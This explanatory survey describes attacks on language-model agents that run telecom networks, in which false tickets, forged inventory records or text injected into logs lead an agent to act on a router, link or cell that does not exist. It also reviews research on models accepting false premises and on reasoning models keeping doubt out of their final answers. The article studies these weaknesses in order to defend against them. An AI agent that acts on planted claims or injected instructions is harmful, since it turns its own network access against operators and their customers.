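# Hallucination exploitation against language-model network agents: false beliefs about nonexistent infrastructure

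## What is a network agent, and how does it know what the network contains?

A network agent is software built around a language model that reads data about a communications network, plans what to do, and calls tools to diagnose the network or change its settings. Telecom operators have run such agents on live mobile networks since at least November 2025, and researchers are developing them for company networks and data centres too. Unlike a technician on site, an agent relies entirely on descriptions, such as a complaint, an alarm, or a record that places a router in a particular building. If a description is wrong, the agent may try to diagnose or reconfigure something that does not exist. In hallucination exploitation, someone deliberately uses this weakness to make the agent believe in a nonexistent part of the network. Here, "believe" means only that the agent treats the thing as real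 in its reasoning and commands. An agent's exposure depends first on where it gets its information about the network.

### The parts of a network

*LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache et al., 2026) divides mobile networks into a radio access network, a transport network and a core network. In the radio access network, base stations exchange radio signals with phones. Each base station serves one or more cells. A cell is the area that one set of antennas covers on a given frequency. The transport network carries traffic onward through routers, which direct each packet of data to its next stop, and over links, which are the fibre, cable or radio connections between two devices. The core network identifies subscribers, sets up their sessions and passes their traffic to the internet. A slice is a virtual network that runs across all three parts and shares their physical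 equipment but has its own performance guarantees, for example for a factory or an ambulance service. Office and data-centre networks usually have no cells or slices, but they have many routers and links. "Network element" covers any of these things.

A router is a physical device that someone can inspect, but a slice is a set of software settings that an operator can create in the morning and delete by evening. Whether an element exists therefore often depends on the time, and an agent can be wrong about it just because its information is out of date.

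Operators usually configure network elements through controllers, which are programs that manage many elements together. The controller of a transport network keeps a view of the whole topology (which device connects to which) and uses it to compute routes. Open radio access networks, which let an operator mix equipment and software from different suppliers, have two controllers. The near-real-time controller hosts applications called xApps, which adjust the radio network in under a second. The non-real-time controller hosts rApps, which set policy over longer periods. Outside companies can write both kinds of application. According to NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report by an alliance of mobile operators, language-model agents will reason about the slow, complicated decisions and call the existing controllers and applications as tools with a limited scope,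 mostly without replacing them.

Two sets of data describe all these elements. Telemetry consists of the logs, metrics, traces of individual requests, and alarms that the network generates about itself. The inventory is the operator's authoritative record of which elements exist and how they connect.

### The agent's loop

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it only produces text. An agent adds software that turns some of this text into tool calls, such as a query to a monitoring database or a command to a controller, and returns the results to the model as text. The agent observes, plans, calls a tool, reads the result, and then either acts or repeats these steps.

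Suppose an employee at a branch office files a ticket saying that the site has been slow all morning. The agent reads the ticket and looks up the site in the inventory, which lists one router there with two links. It queries the router's counters and sees that one link is dropping packets. A bad cable could cause that, but so could a change in settings, so the agent reads the change log and finds that someone changed the link's settings shortly before the trouble began. It proposes restoring the old settings and attaches its evidence. An engineer approves, a tool applies the change, and the agent reads the counters again to see whether the loss has stopped.

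On a large operator's network, the same job passes through several agents. In NGMN's worked example, a customer's ticket goes to an agent that oversees the whole network. This agent delegates to one for the radio domain, which delegates to a more specialised one. The radio agent may return a cause in which it has only limited confidence. The overseeing agent then consults the core-network agent and, if the two name different causes, has to decide between them. The job may still end with an engineer visiting the site.

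In *AgentxGCore*, Santana and Dias (2026) built a smaller system of this type for the core network. Their planner agent reads the network's state through monitoring tools and judges whether the network meets the operator's stated goals. If it does not, the planner draws up a plan, and an executor agent checks that the plan is feasible, picks the tools and runs them. The executor keeps a memory of recent actions and network states, up to a fixed length.

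*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, formalizes the loop. In slightly different notation, let $s_t$ be the true state of the network at time $t$. The agent's tools return an observation $o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t)$, drawn from a distribution that depends on that state. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each next state, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent must choose its action from a set $A_k$, which represents its level of authority: the tools it may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass before a change goes through.

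The agent never has access to $s_t$, so it must infer from $o_t$ whether a certain cell exists. In the branch office example, the agent tested whether the link was healthy, but it relied on the inventory for the existence of the router and both links. It had no reason to consider whether they existed, and the loop does not require it to. The formulas also assume that observations come from the real network, but an attacker can forge some of them.

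### Where the picture comes from

An agent can draw on seven sources, which differ a good deal in who can write to them and how quickly they go out of date.

| Source | Who can write to it | How fresh it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's developer and, indirectly, anyone whose text the developer collected | Fixed when training ends |
| Prompt or ticket | Engineers, help-desk staff, customers, alarm software | Current when filed, then ages as the fault develops |
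| Telemetry | Network devices and the software that collects their reports; users too, where their input ends up in a log | Seconds to minutes old, with gaps |
| Inventory | The operator's planners and engineers, and automatic discovery tools | As good as the last update |
| Retrieved documents | Staff who write manuals and incident reports; for public web pages, anybody | Often months or years old |
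| Memory | The agent itself, from whatever it read earlier | As old as the entry |
| Messages from other agents | Agents for other domains, perhaps from other suppliers | Only as fresh as what the sender read |

Training gives an agent general knowledge of networks, such as what a base station does and how suppliers tend to name their interfaces, but almost no information about which base stations a particular operator owns. Any specific element that an agent names from training alone is a guess, even if the name fits the operator's usual pattern.

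Bilal and colleagues propose grading the operational sources by trust. They treat policies, approved configurations and inventory entries with a named owner as authoritative, and tickets, manuals and incident reports as advisory. They class chat logs, outside documents and log text that users can influence as untrusted, and telemetry as a whole as "mixed". Their working rule is that untrusted material may suggest a hypothesis but must not drive a change without an independent check. The rule is sensible, but it leaves a problem with advisory sources. Most of this work starts with a complaint in a ticket, which is free text from somebody who may be mistaken or lying.

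The inventory has the most authority on what exists, but people and programs have to maintain it, so a router that a technician removed on Tuesday may stay listed until somebody updates the entry. Telemetry is much more recent but incomplete. Bilal and colleagues list missing coverage and sampling bias among its usual failings, so a router that sends no data may have lost power, may never have been monitored, or may not exist. Even good telemetry soon goes out of date. Jason Lovelace, a product manager at IBM, told a networking conference that with delays of up to a few minutes an AI system is no longer judging the network in real time, according to TechTarget's *Why AI in network operations requires human judgment* (2026).

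Operators combine these sources in different ways. NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026) describes agents that use a graph of the Japanese operator's network topology, together with live traffic and alarm data from more than one million devices. No engineer knows that many devices by name, so reading the agent's report isn't enough to spot an invented one.

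Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian also draws on sources outside the operator. Geelen, reporting for the operator in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, says the agent has been live in Germany since November 2025 and looks after the radio network during large public events. According to an earlier announcement by Geelen, one component scans online directories and social media for coming events and estimates their size and location, and the agent then verifies these findings automatically. A second component works out whether the nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, and a third reallocates resources or adjusts the configuration. A production agent therefore already takes in text that any member of the public can write, and that text can lead to a change in the network. An invented festival could mislead the agent about an event rather than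 about what the network contains, and the system also uses the operator's own inventory and monitoring data.

Memory and messages add a further difficulty because they repeat what an agent took from another source, and can lose the date and origin. The length limit in Santana and Dias's system eventually pushes out old states, but a memory without such a limit could keep an element long after its removal from the network. NGMN envisages agents that exchange fault reports, status data and analyses directly or through a shared data store. It also lists the lack of standards for sharing context as a gap, and warns that agents in different domains may work against each other because they understand the situation differently.

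### How far operators had got by late 2026

The industry measures network autonomy on a scale from TM Forum, a trade association of telecom companies. Level 0 means manual operation with some help in monitoring, and Level 5 means a fully autonomous network. According to NGMN, networks at Levels 2 and 3 automate tasks within separate domains, while people still make or approve the decisions. At Level 4, the software handles routine and complex faults by itself within limits that people have set, and people handle the exceptions. NGMN places most operators at Level 2 or 3, and fault management in the core network generally at Level 3.

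Surveys give figures that are hard to reconcile. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies found 21% working at Level 3 or above overall. The same article cites an Accenture study that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the levels are assessed, since TM Forum found its own assessment tool too subjective and is revising it.

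The number of Level 4 certificates rose from 15 across six providers to 53 across 20 within about a year, with 87% of them in Asia, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). These certificates cover particular tasks, not whole networks. Malaysia's DNB holds one for three of the five categories of radio fault that TM Forum assesses, and people supervise the system, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia*. DNB says those three categories make up 98% of its daily incidents. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* includes the objection that automating a single function should not count as Level 4. The levels also don't indicate whether a language model does the work, because TM Forum drew up the scale in 2019, before such agents existed.

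Measurement has started to improve. In November 2026 China Unicom became the first operator to complete a standardised assessment of core-network fault management on live data. It scored 3.8, and 98.3% of its system's diagnoses succeeded, according to the PR Newswire press release *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026). That rate is high, but it covers only faults the network actually had during the test, so it doesn't show how the system would treat a report about equipment that doesn't exist.

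Network agents mostly read, diagnose and recommend. NTT DOCOMO's system, in commercial use since 4 February 2026, detects anomalies, identifies the likely point of failure and recommends actions to maintenance engineers. The operator says the system has cut response time for complex failures by more than half. The analyst Okeleke (2026) found in *Agentic AI in telecoms* that most operators were still piloting agentic AI in August 2026. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined, eight could only read and diagnose. The other five could propose changes or make limited ones, but none demonstrated the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

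RAN Guardian goes further. According to Geelen, it autonomously triggered over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five that reached peak load. These are small interventions in a narrow task, but Deutsche Telekom is extending the agent to the Czech Republic and Croatia. The company also planned the first production releases of a successor, MINDR, for later in 2026. MINDR is meant to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks together.

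Where a human still approves changes therefore depends on the operator and the task. NGMN's fault-handling design lets agents carry out repairs automatically or under human oversight, depending on the assessed risk. NGMN suggests that operators first run a system capable of Level 4 under supervision, then loosen it as trust grows. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports a survey by TM Forum and IBM in which 72% of providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it.

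## What counts as hallucination exploitation?

Hallucination exploitation is an attack in which someone gives a network agent an input that makes it treat a nonexistent element as real, and the agent then takes a decision that it would not otherwise have taken. Let $E(t)$ be the set of elements that exist in the network at time $t$, and let $B(t)$ be the set that the agent treats as existing at that time. The attack requires some element $e$ such that

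$$e \in B(t), \qquad e \notin E(t),$$

and the agent's decision must depend on $e$.

$B(t)$ is one part of the agent's belief state, the term *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses for the agent's picture of an environment it cannot observe directly. The belief state also includes whether elements are healthy and how much traffic they carry. An agent can be wrong about health or traffic without believing in anything that doesn't exist.

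In the earlier branch office example, one of two links was dropping packets and the agent proposed restoring the link's old settings. If the ticket also mentions a backup link that the site does not have, the agent may decide to shut down the faulty link and let the backup carry its traffic. The attack has then succeeded, because the false belief in a backup changed the agent's decision. If the agent mentions the backup but restores the old settings anyway, it holds a false belief that did not affect its decision.

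To show that a decision depended on $e$, a tester has to compare the agent's behaviour with and without $e$ in the input. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester needs many runs of both versions. The rest of the input should be worded identically. In *FaulT-Bench*, a test of troubleshooting agents, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) found that phrasing alone changed diagnostic accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points, depending mainly on how much of the ticket the agent could verify.

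### Three degrees of success

An attack can succeed to three degrees. In the lowest, the agent states the false belief, for example by writing in its diagnosis that the office has a backup link. In the next, the agent bases a decision on that belief and either recommends shutting the faulty link or issues the command to do so. In the highest, the network changes and the office is left with one link.

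Stating a false belief without acting on it does not meet the definition, but the statement can still do harm if a person or another agent reads it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines attacks on language models that read security logs but cannot act. It counts a misleading summary as a successful attack because the summary can delay the human analyst's response.

A decision may never change the network, for example because an engineer withholds approval. A command addressed to a nonexistent link will also usually fail, because no device can carry it out. The damage therefore falls mainly on real elements, such as the faulty link that was still carrying some traffic. Even an accepted command does not prove that the network changed as intended. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 139 groups of papers on decision software for networks, distinguishes a device's acknowledgement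 from a verified outcome. A test that counts only acknowledgements could overstate the harm.

### Four routes to the same false belief

The agent can come to believe in the backup link in four ways.

| Route | How the backup link gets in | Hallucination in the strict sense? | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | No source mentions a backup, but the model adds one because similar sites have one | Yes | Looking up the link in the inventory |
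| False premise | The ticket takes the backup for granted, and the agent accepts it | Yes | The same lookup, provided that it happens however confident the ticket sounds |
| Forged evidence | Someone has put a false record of the link in the inventory | No | A second source that the attacker cannot write to |
| Prompt injection | Text in a log tells the agent to use the backup, and the agent obeys | No | Controls outside the model that decide whose text can authorise an action |

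Language models invent network details even when no one is attacking them. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) lists nonexistent device models among the common hallucinations in its field. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) reports a trial in which 105 engineers used a chatbot while building and running a large exhibition network in Japan. The chatbot had to write device commands from its own knowledge, and about 15% of them contained syntax errors. No automatic check rejects an invented network link in a written diagnosis the way a device immediately rejects a malformed command.

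An attacker can make a model hallucinate on purpose. Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *LLM Lies*. They chose a false answer in advance, then searched for an input that would make the model produce it. Some of the inputs were ordinary questions with a few words replaced, and others were strings of nonsense.

They also gave a mathematical argument, which concerns attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. In simplified notation, let $v_j$ be the vector that represents the text at position $j$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average,

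$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W v_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1,$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix and the $A_{ij}$ are the weights. If an attacker could move every $v_j$ to the same chosen vector $v^*$, the output would be $Wv^*$ whatever the weights were. This is a fairly weak result, since it amounts to replacing the whole input, and real text consists of separate words that nobody can adjust continuously. The experiments matter more. Altered questions produced the chosen falsehood in 92.31% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 53.85% on LLaMA2-7B-chat, two small open models of the time. Nonsense strings succeeded in 80.77% and 30.77%. These four figures are exactly what 24, 14, 21 and 8 successes out of 26 would give, so the test was probably small.

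The search also required access to the model's internal calculations, which someone filing a ticket with a telecom operator would not normally have. The models answered general-knowledge questions and had no tools to check anything. Yao and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose a model's hallucination, but their success rates are of little use for predicting how a network agent in 2026 would respond.

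### Strict and wide uses of the word

In the strict sense, a hallucination is something the model states as fact although neither the available evidence nor the world supports it. A backup link that the agent invents clearly qualifies. So does one it accepts from a ticket, because a ticket is only a claim and the inventory lists two links. Even an agent without access to the inventory could say that it had not confirmed the backup.

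Forged evidence is different because the agent reaches a false belief through sound reasoning. It looks up the link, finds it in a record it has reason to trust, and draws the conclusion a careful engineer would draw from the same record. An agent following an injected instruction acts as if the link exists because it was instructed to, and may never have considered whether it does.

Several works make similar distinctions. Lin and colleagues describe agent hallucination as an error that often arises within the agent. *ElecBench* (2024), a test of language models for running power grids, distinguishes hallucination, which is entirely fictional content, from misinformation, which can come from misread data or faulty reasoning. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, confines hallucination to cases where the input is benign and the model's own defects cause the error.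 That definition seems too narrow because it would exclude a false premise planted by an attacker, even though the model makes the same mistake whether the person who wrote the ticket was lying or confused.

Other authors use "hallucination" for almost any false output. Yao and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer outside the set of true statements, however the model arrived at it. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses "hallucination injection" for falsehoods that an attacker trains into a model, such as the claim that McDonald's is an AI company. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes hallucination as a data risk because contaminated training data can cause it.

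"Hallucination exploitation" is used here in the wide sense, covering all four routes, because an operator who reads about a nonexistent link in a diagnosis cannot tell from the text how it got there, and the route can change as the belief spreads. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correctly formatted report can carry one radio-network agent's hallucination to others. The belief then starts as the sender's invention but reaches the receiver as a false report from a source it normally trusts.

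### Why the route decides the defence

A simple lookup can catch many of the things that a model invents. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) checks each tool call an agent makes against a register of real tools and the arguments they accept. For network elements, an inventory could serve as the register. The method has trouble when several registers are merged, because names collide. The study recorded 154 hallucinations in that setting, some from leading models that had made none with a single register. An operator that combined separate inventories for its radio, transport and core networks might well have the same problem.

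The lookup also works against a false premise, but only if something triggers it, and an agent that already accepts the ticket as true may not run it. Software outside the model can run the lookup every time.

The same lookup does not help against forged evidence and can do harm, because it appears to confirm the false element. A model that reasons better will not help either. The defence has to come from a source that the attacker has not reached, such as a direct measurement. Li and colleagues distinguish checking the observed state from checking whether an action is feasible, which matters here because an action can be feasible in a network that differs from the real one.

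Prompt injection raises the question of whether an instruction is authorised. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a test of injection attacks on network-operations agents, separates text that describes an approval from the trusted record that grants one. The agent may propose any action, but software outside the model checks the record before allowing a high-impact change. An inventory lookup alone would be a poor defence, because an attacker whose instructions the agent obeys can name a real router. That attack may be more dangerous, but it falls outside the definition because it involves no nonexistent element.

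Real attacks can combine a false statement with pressure to act on it. For example, some of the test messages that Shayoni and colleagues used claim that a manager has already approved a change, or that a new runbook (a set of operating instructions) overrides the usual rules.

### Hard cases

A decommissioned cell that is still listed in the inventory is no longer in $E(t)$, so an agent that relies on the entry has a false belief. An outdated entry alone is not an attack. It becomes one if somebody files a ticket about the cell to draw the agent to the old entry, and the agent decides differently as a result. The attacker doesn't need to break into the inventory or forge evidence, because a lookup would return the false entry and support the attacker's claim.

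A planned site that engineers have not yet built is also absent from $E(t)$. An agent can correctly include it in next year's capacity forecast as a future site, but it makes a mistake if it sends traffic there today. Many planning records will contain both built and unbuilt sites, so a lookup has to check a site's status and date as well as its name.

A ticket may refer to a real router by the wrong name, so the sets $E(t)$ and $B(t)$ must contain devices, not labels. If the agent works out which router the ticket means, the wrong name does no harm. If the name belongs to another real router, the agent may reconfigure the wrong device, and a lookup will miss the error because the name is valid. This is mistaken identity, since both devices exist. The case meets the definition only if the agent concludes that one router is two and then relies on the one that doesn't exist.

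A real link that is down still exists. An agent that believes it is working is wrong about its condition, and an attacker might exploit that too, but $e$ belongs to both sets. This is less clear for a slice, or any other element that exists only as software settings, than for a fibre cable, since an operator may disable the settings or delete them. A disabled slice still has a configuration that someone can turn back on, so it makes sense to count it as existing until somebody deletes it. If a controller drops inactive links from its topology view, that view cannot serve as $E(t)$ because it lists only what works at the moment.

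An attacker could also hide a real element from the agent, so that $e$ is in $E(t)$ but not in $B(t)$. This is a different attack, though it might be just as harmful.

### The attacker

Security researchers describe attackers by their abilities, knowledge and goals. Bilal and colleagues consider an attacker's capabilities, goals and reachable attack surfaces. Gaba, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems*, add the attacker's knowledge and distinguish passive, active and insider attackers. An attacker who only eavesdrops cannot carry out hallucination exploitation, which requires giving the agent an input, but might learn the names of network elements for later use.

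The weakest plausible attacker is an outsider with no password. In the threat model of *Poisoning the Watchtower*, this person sends traffic to a public service, and some of the content ends up in the operator's logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because a faithful log copies certain text exactly as the client sent it, including the string that identifies a browser. A customer or employee who can file a ticket can reach the agent more easily, since the agent is supposed to read the ticket and take it seriously.

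Other attackers reach sources that the agent trusts more. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) considers an attacker who intercepts a request between the user and the network's management system and changes it from $I$ to $I' = f_A(I)$. The function $f_A$ may alter the description of the network's state that accompanies the request, and the management system may then build a harmful configuration from the false description. The attacker with the most access is an insider or intruder who can edit the inventory itself, so a check that relies on the inventory fails.

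The attacker may need to know very little. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the outsider knows that a language model reads the logs somewhere but has not seen its instructions. An attacker can write a ticket that mentions "the backup link" without knowing the operator's naming scheme, but would need to know it to make a more specific claim. Shayoni and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker who can read the rules of their protective software but cannot change the approval records. They acknowledge that if those records are compromised, the software cannot distinguish a forged approval from a valid one.

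Bilal and colleagues list unsafe actions, disruption of the operators' work, and data theft as attackers' goals. Making an agent believe in a nonexistent element best serves the first two. The agent may make a harmful change, or engineers may spend hours on a problem that doesn't exist while the real one continues. In either case the attacker doesn't need access to a controller, because the agent misuses its own legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy problem.

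### How much direct evidence exists

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that measures what a telecom agent does after an attacker makes it believe in a nonexistent cell, link, router or slice.

The closest studies each lack an important part of the attack. Tseng and colleagues gave three agents tickets about faults that did not exist, and the agents wrongly diagnosed up to 24% of healthy networks. This is good evidence that a false ticket can mislead an agent, but the tickets invented faults rather than equipment, and there was no attacker. Shayoni and colleagues did include an attacker, and 82.5% of 240 attacks led the model to choose an unsafe action when no defence was in place. However, the false element was often an approval or an instruction, and the test covered only a single choice of tool by three small open models. Outside telecoms, *PS-HalluBench*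 (2026) tests models on power-system questions with valid and invalid premises. This is close to the false-premise route but doesn't involve an attacker or a live grid.

Researchers describe the same gap. Bilal and colleagues found few security tests specific to network and IT operations, although one, AIOpsDoom, directly tests manipulated telemetry. Bose and Adyapak (2026), of the equipment maker Ericsson, write in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* that most security research on language models is not tailored to telecoms. They see a need for specialised testbeds, including ones that measure responses to spoofed tickets. *NetInspector* (2026), a system that verifies requests for network policies and filters the entities named in them, covers honest mistakes by staff but leaves deliberate attacks out of scope.

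The evidence is thinnest for attacks that actually change a network. Gaba and colleagues trace a path from a malicious ticket or log to a wrongly configured slice, but they call the effect on the network an extrapolation from other fields that needs study in testbeds. General research on agents has a similar imbalance. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security. Of these, 66% dealt with attacks on the agent's inputs and only 4.7% with weaknesses in how it acts. It is reasonable to expect that some network agents would accept a nonexistent element, but no one can yet quantify how often they would do so or how often the network would change as a result.

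## Why do language models accept things that do not exist?

A language model can accept a nonexistent network element for several reasons. Suppose an operator's inventory lists three cells at one site: NORTH-1, NORTH-2 and NORTH-3. An engineer gives a model this list and asks why NORTH-4 is dropping calls. The model should reply that the list contains no NORTH-4, but it may instead explain why the cell is dropping calls.

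### What a database does with the same question

When a database searches for a row named NORTH-4 and finds nothing, the meaning of the empty result depends on a convention. The closed-world assumption treats the record as complete, so the answer is "there is no NORTH-4". Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry shows only that nobody recorded the cell, so the answer is "unknown". The closed-world assumption wrongly rules out a cell that a technician installed yesterday and nobody has entered yet, while the open-world assumption can never rule out a missing cell. Under either assumption, the database does not produce an explanation for the dropped calls.

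A language model has no such convention built in. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far, and several features of this text make an explanation likely. In most writing, a reason follows a "why" question. The three names make NORTH-4 look like the next in a series. Interference and overload are common causes of dropped calls, so either would be a plausible answer for any cell. The list makes an explanation less likely, but it is only one more piece of text. A good model would probably notice the problem with three cells, but it could more easily miss it with thousands of cells and a ticket that mentions NORTH-4 in passing.

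Some theorists define hallucination in a closed-world way. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is a statement contained in the model's training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if it can produce statements that Wikipedia does not contain. But even a model that never did this would only have learned which statements Wikipedia contains, and Wikipedia does not list the cells an operator is running today.

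### Training that rewards a guess

Developers train a model in two stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, and post-training, in which they adjust it to give better answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages encourage guessing.

Their argument about pretraining links producing an answer to recognising one. Divide the plausible answers into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. Now take a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors, and count the model as accepting an answer if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of this mixture that the model sorts wrongly (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself produces errors then satisfies

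$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is usually small after pretraining. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will therefore produce wrong ones, even if its training text was free of errors.

Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern predicts them and each has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An operator's cells are even harder to get right than obscure birthdays, because most probably never appear in the training text.

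The bound matters most for questions with many possible wrong answers, such as where NORTH-4 is. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is at least 1, and the lower bound is zero even for a model that labels answers valid or invalid at random ($\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$). The bound therefore gives a reason to expect a model to invent answers when asked about the properties of NORTH-4, but not when asked whether it exists. It also describes a pretrained model answering from memory, whereas a network agent may have the inventory in its context.

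Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing earns $p - L(1-p)$, which is better than abstaining only when

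$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated how the answers would be scored. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Asking each question twice and withholding the answer if the two replies disagreed reduced errors, but in the ordinary test it also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would therefore have a reason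 to reject this remedy. The questions all had correct answers, so the experiment is evidence of overconfidence in general, and only indirectly of a tendency to accept false premises.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, using 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. The questions involve false premises, unknown answers, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context or unclear intent. The study ran 20 models and measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model held back. A smaller model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

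No model did well consistently, and false premises were among the things models kept struggling with. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as with 8 billion.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning versions gave more correct answers to answerable questions. In a separate series of models saved at successive stages of post-training, abstention mostly improved early on, then fell after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits Kalai's account quite well. However, the 24% figure rests on only two pairs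 of models, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, beat the ordinary GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets.

The written reasoning often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved but fail to indicate when it cannot. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their assessment, they found more doubt, but also more false alarms on questions that had good answers. An operator who reads an agent's reasoning to catch false beliefs may therefore also see more false alarms.

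### Questions that take their object for granted

The question "Why is NORTH-4 dropping calls?" presupposes that NORTH-4 exists, while "Does NORTH-4 exist?" does not. Jung and Gonen (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *PhantomBench*. They built 62,411 plausible names for things that do not exist, mostly by recombining parts of real names, and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked 21 models whether these things existed, what they meant, and when and where they originated, and counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination.

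The six models that answered the whole set hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about existence and 33.4% of questions about meaning. The following results are for made-up events, places and works, which are closer to network elements than made-up technical terms are.

| Model | Hallucinated when asked whether it exists | Hallucinated when asked where it is or took place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 80.4% |
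| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS almost always denied that the thing existed when asked directly, then gave a location for it in four cases out of five. The gap is much smaller for Gemini and reversed for Llama 3.1 8B, so presupposition influences some models much more than others. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports a similar spread. One on-device model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, at least 42 percentage points more than each of three comparable models.

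Asking the model directly is also less reliable outside this kind of test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from an online forum, 500 with a false presupposition and 500 without. Models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked whether the premise was sound, even the better models mostly answered yes. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and unsound ones 0.84. False premises that come from people's real mistakes are probably harder to spot than invented names.

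Models are also less likely to challenge a false premise if they can use it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported statement to arithmetic problems. Some statements supplied a usable number, such as a price, and others were useless for the calculation, such as a person's birthplace. When the statement was usable, four models pointed out 8 to 30 percentage points less often that the problem was unanswerable. One model, given a birthplace, replied that the problem contained no financial information. Given an invented price for the same item, it calculated a total of $42 without comment.

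A ticket with the line "NORTH-4 is running at 95% load" might work in the same way, because it gives an agent a figure to use in a plan. Madiraju cautions that the statements added in the experiment were unsupported but not known to be false, and that nobody had told the models to reject them. "If the price is $3, the total is $42" is a good inference. An agent makes a mistake only if it treats a supposition as an established fact about the network.

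### Names that follow a pattern

Operators name network elements according to a pattern so that they are easy to search and sort. *B.O.D.Y* (Marques, Malcher and de Sousa, 2026) describes a Brazilian university's camera network in which each device name encodes the campus, block and floor. The pattern helps technicians find cameras, but a name for a camera that was never installed can fit it just as well as a real one.

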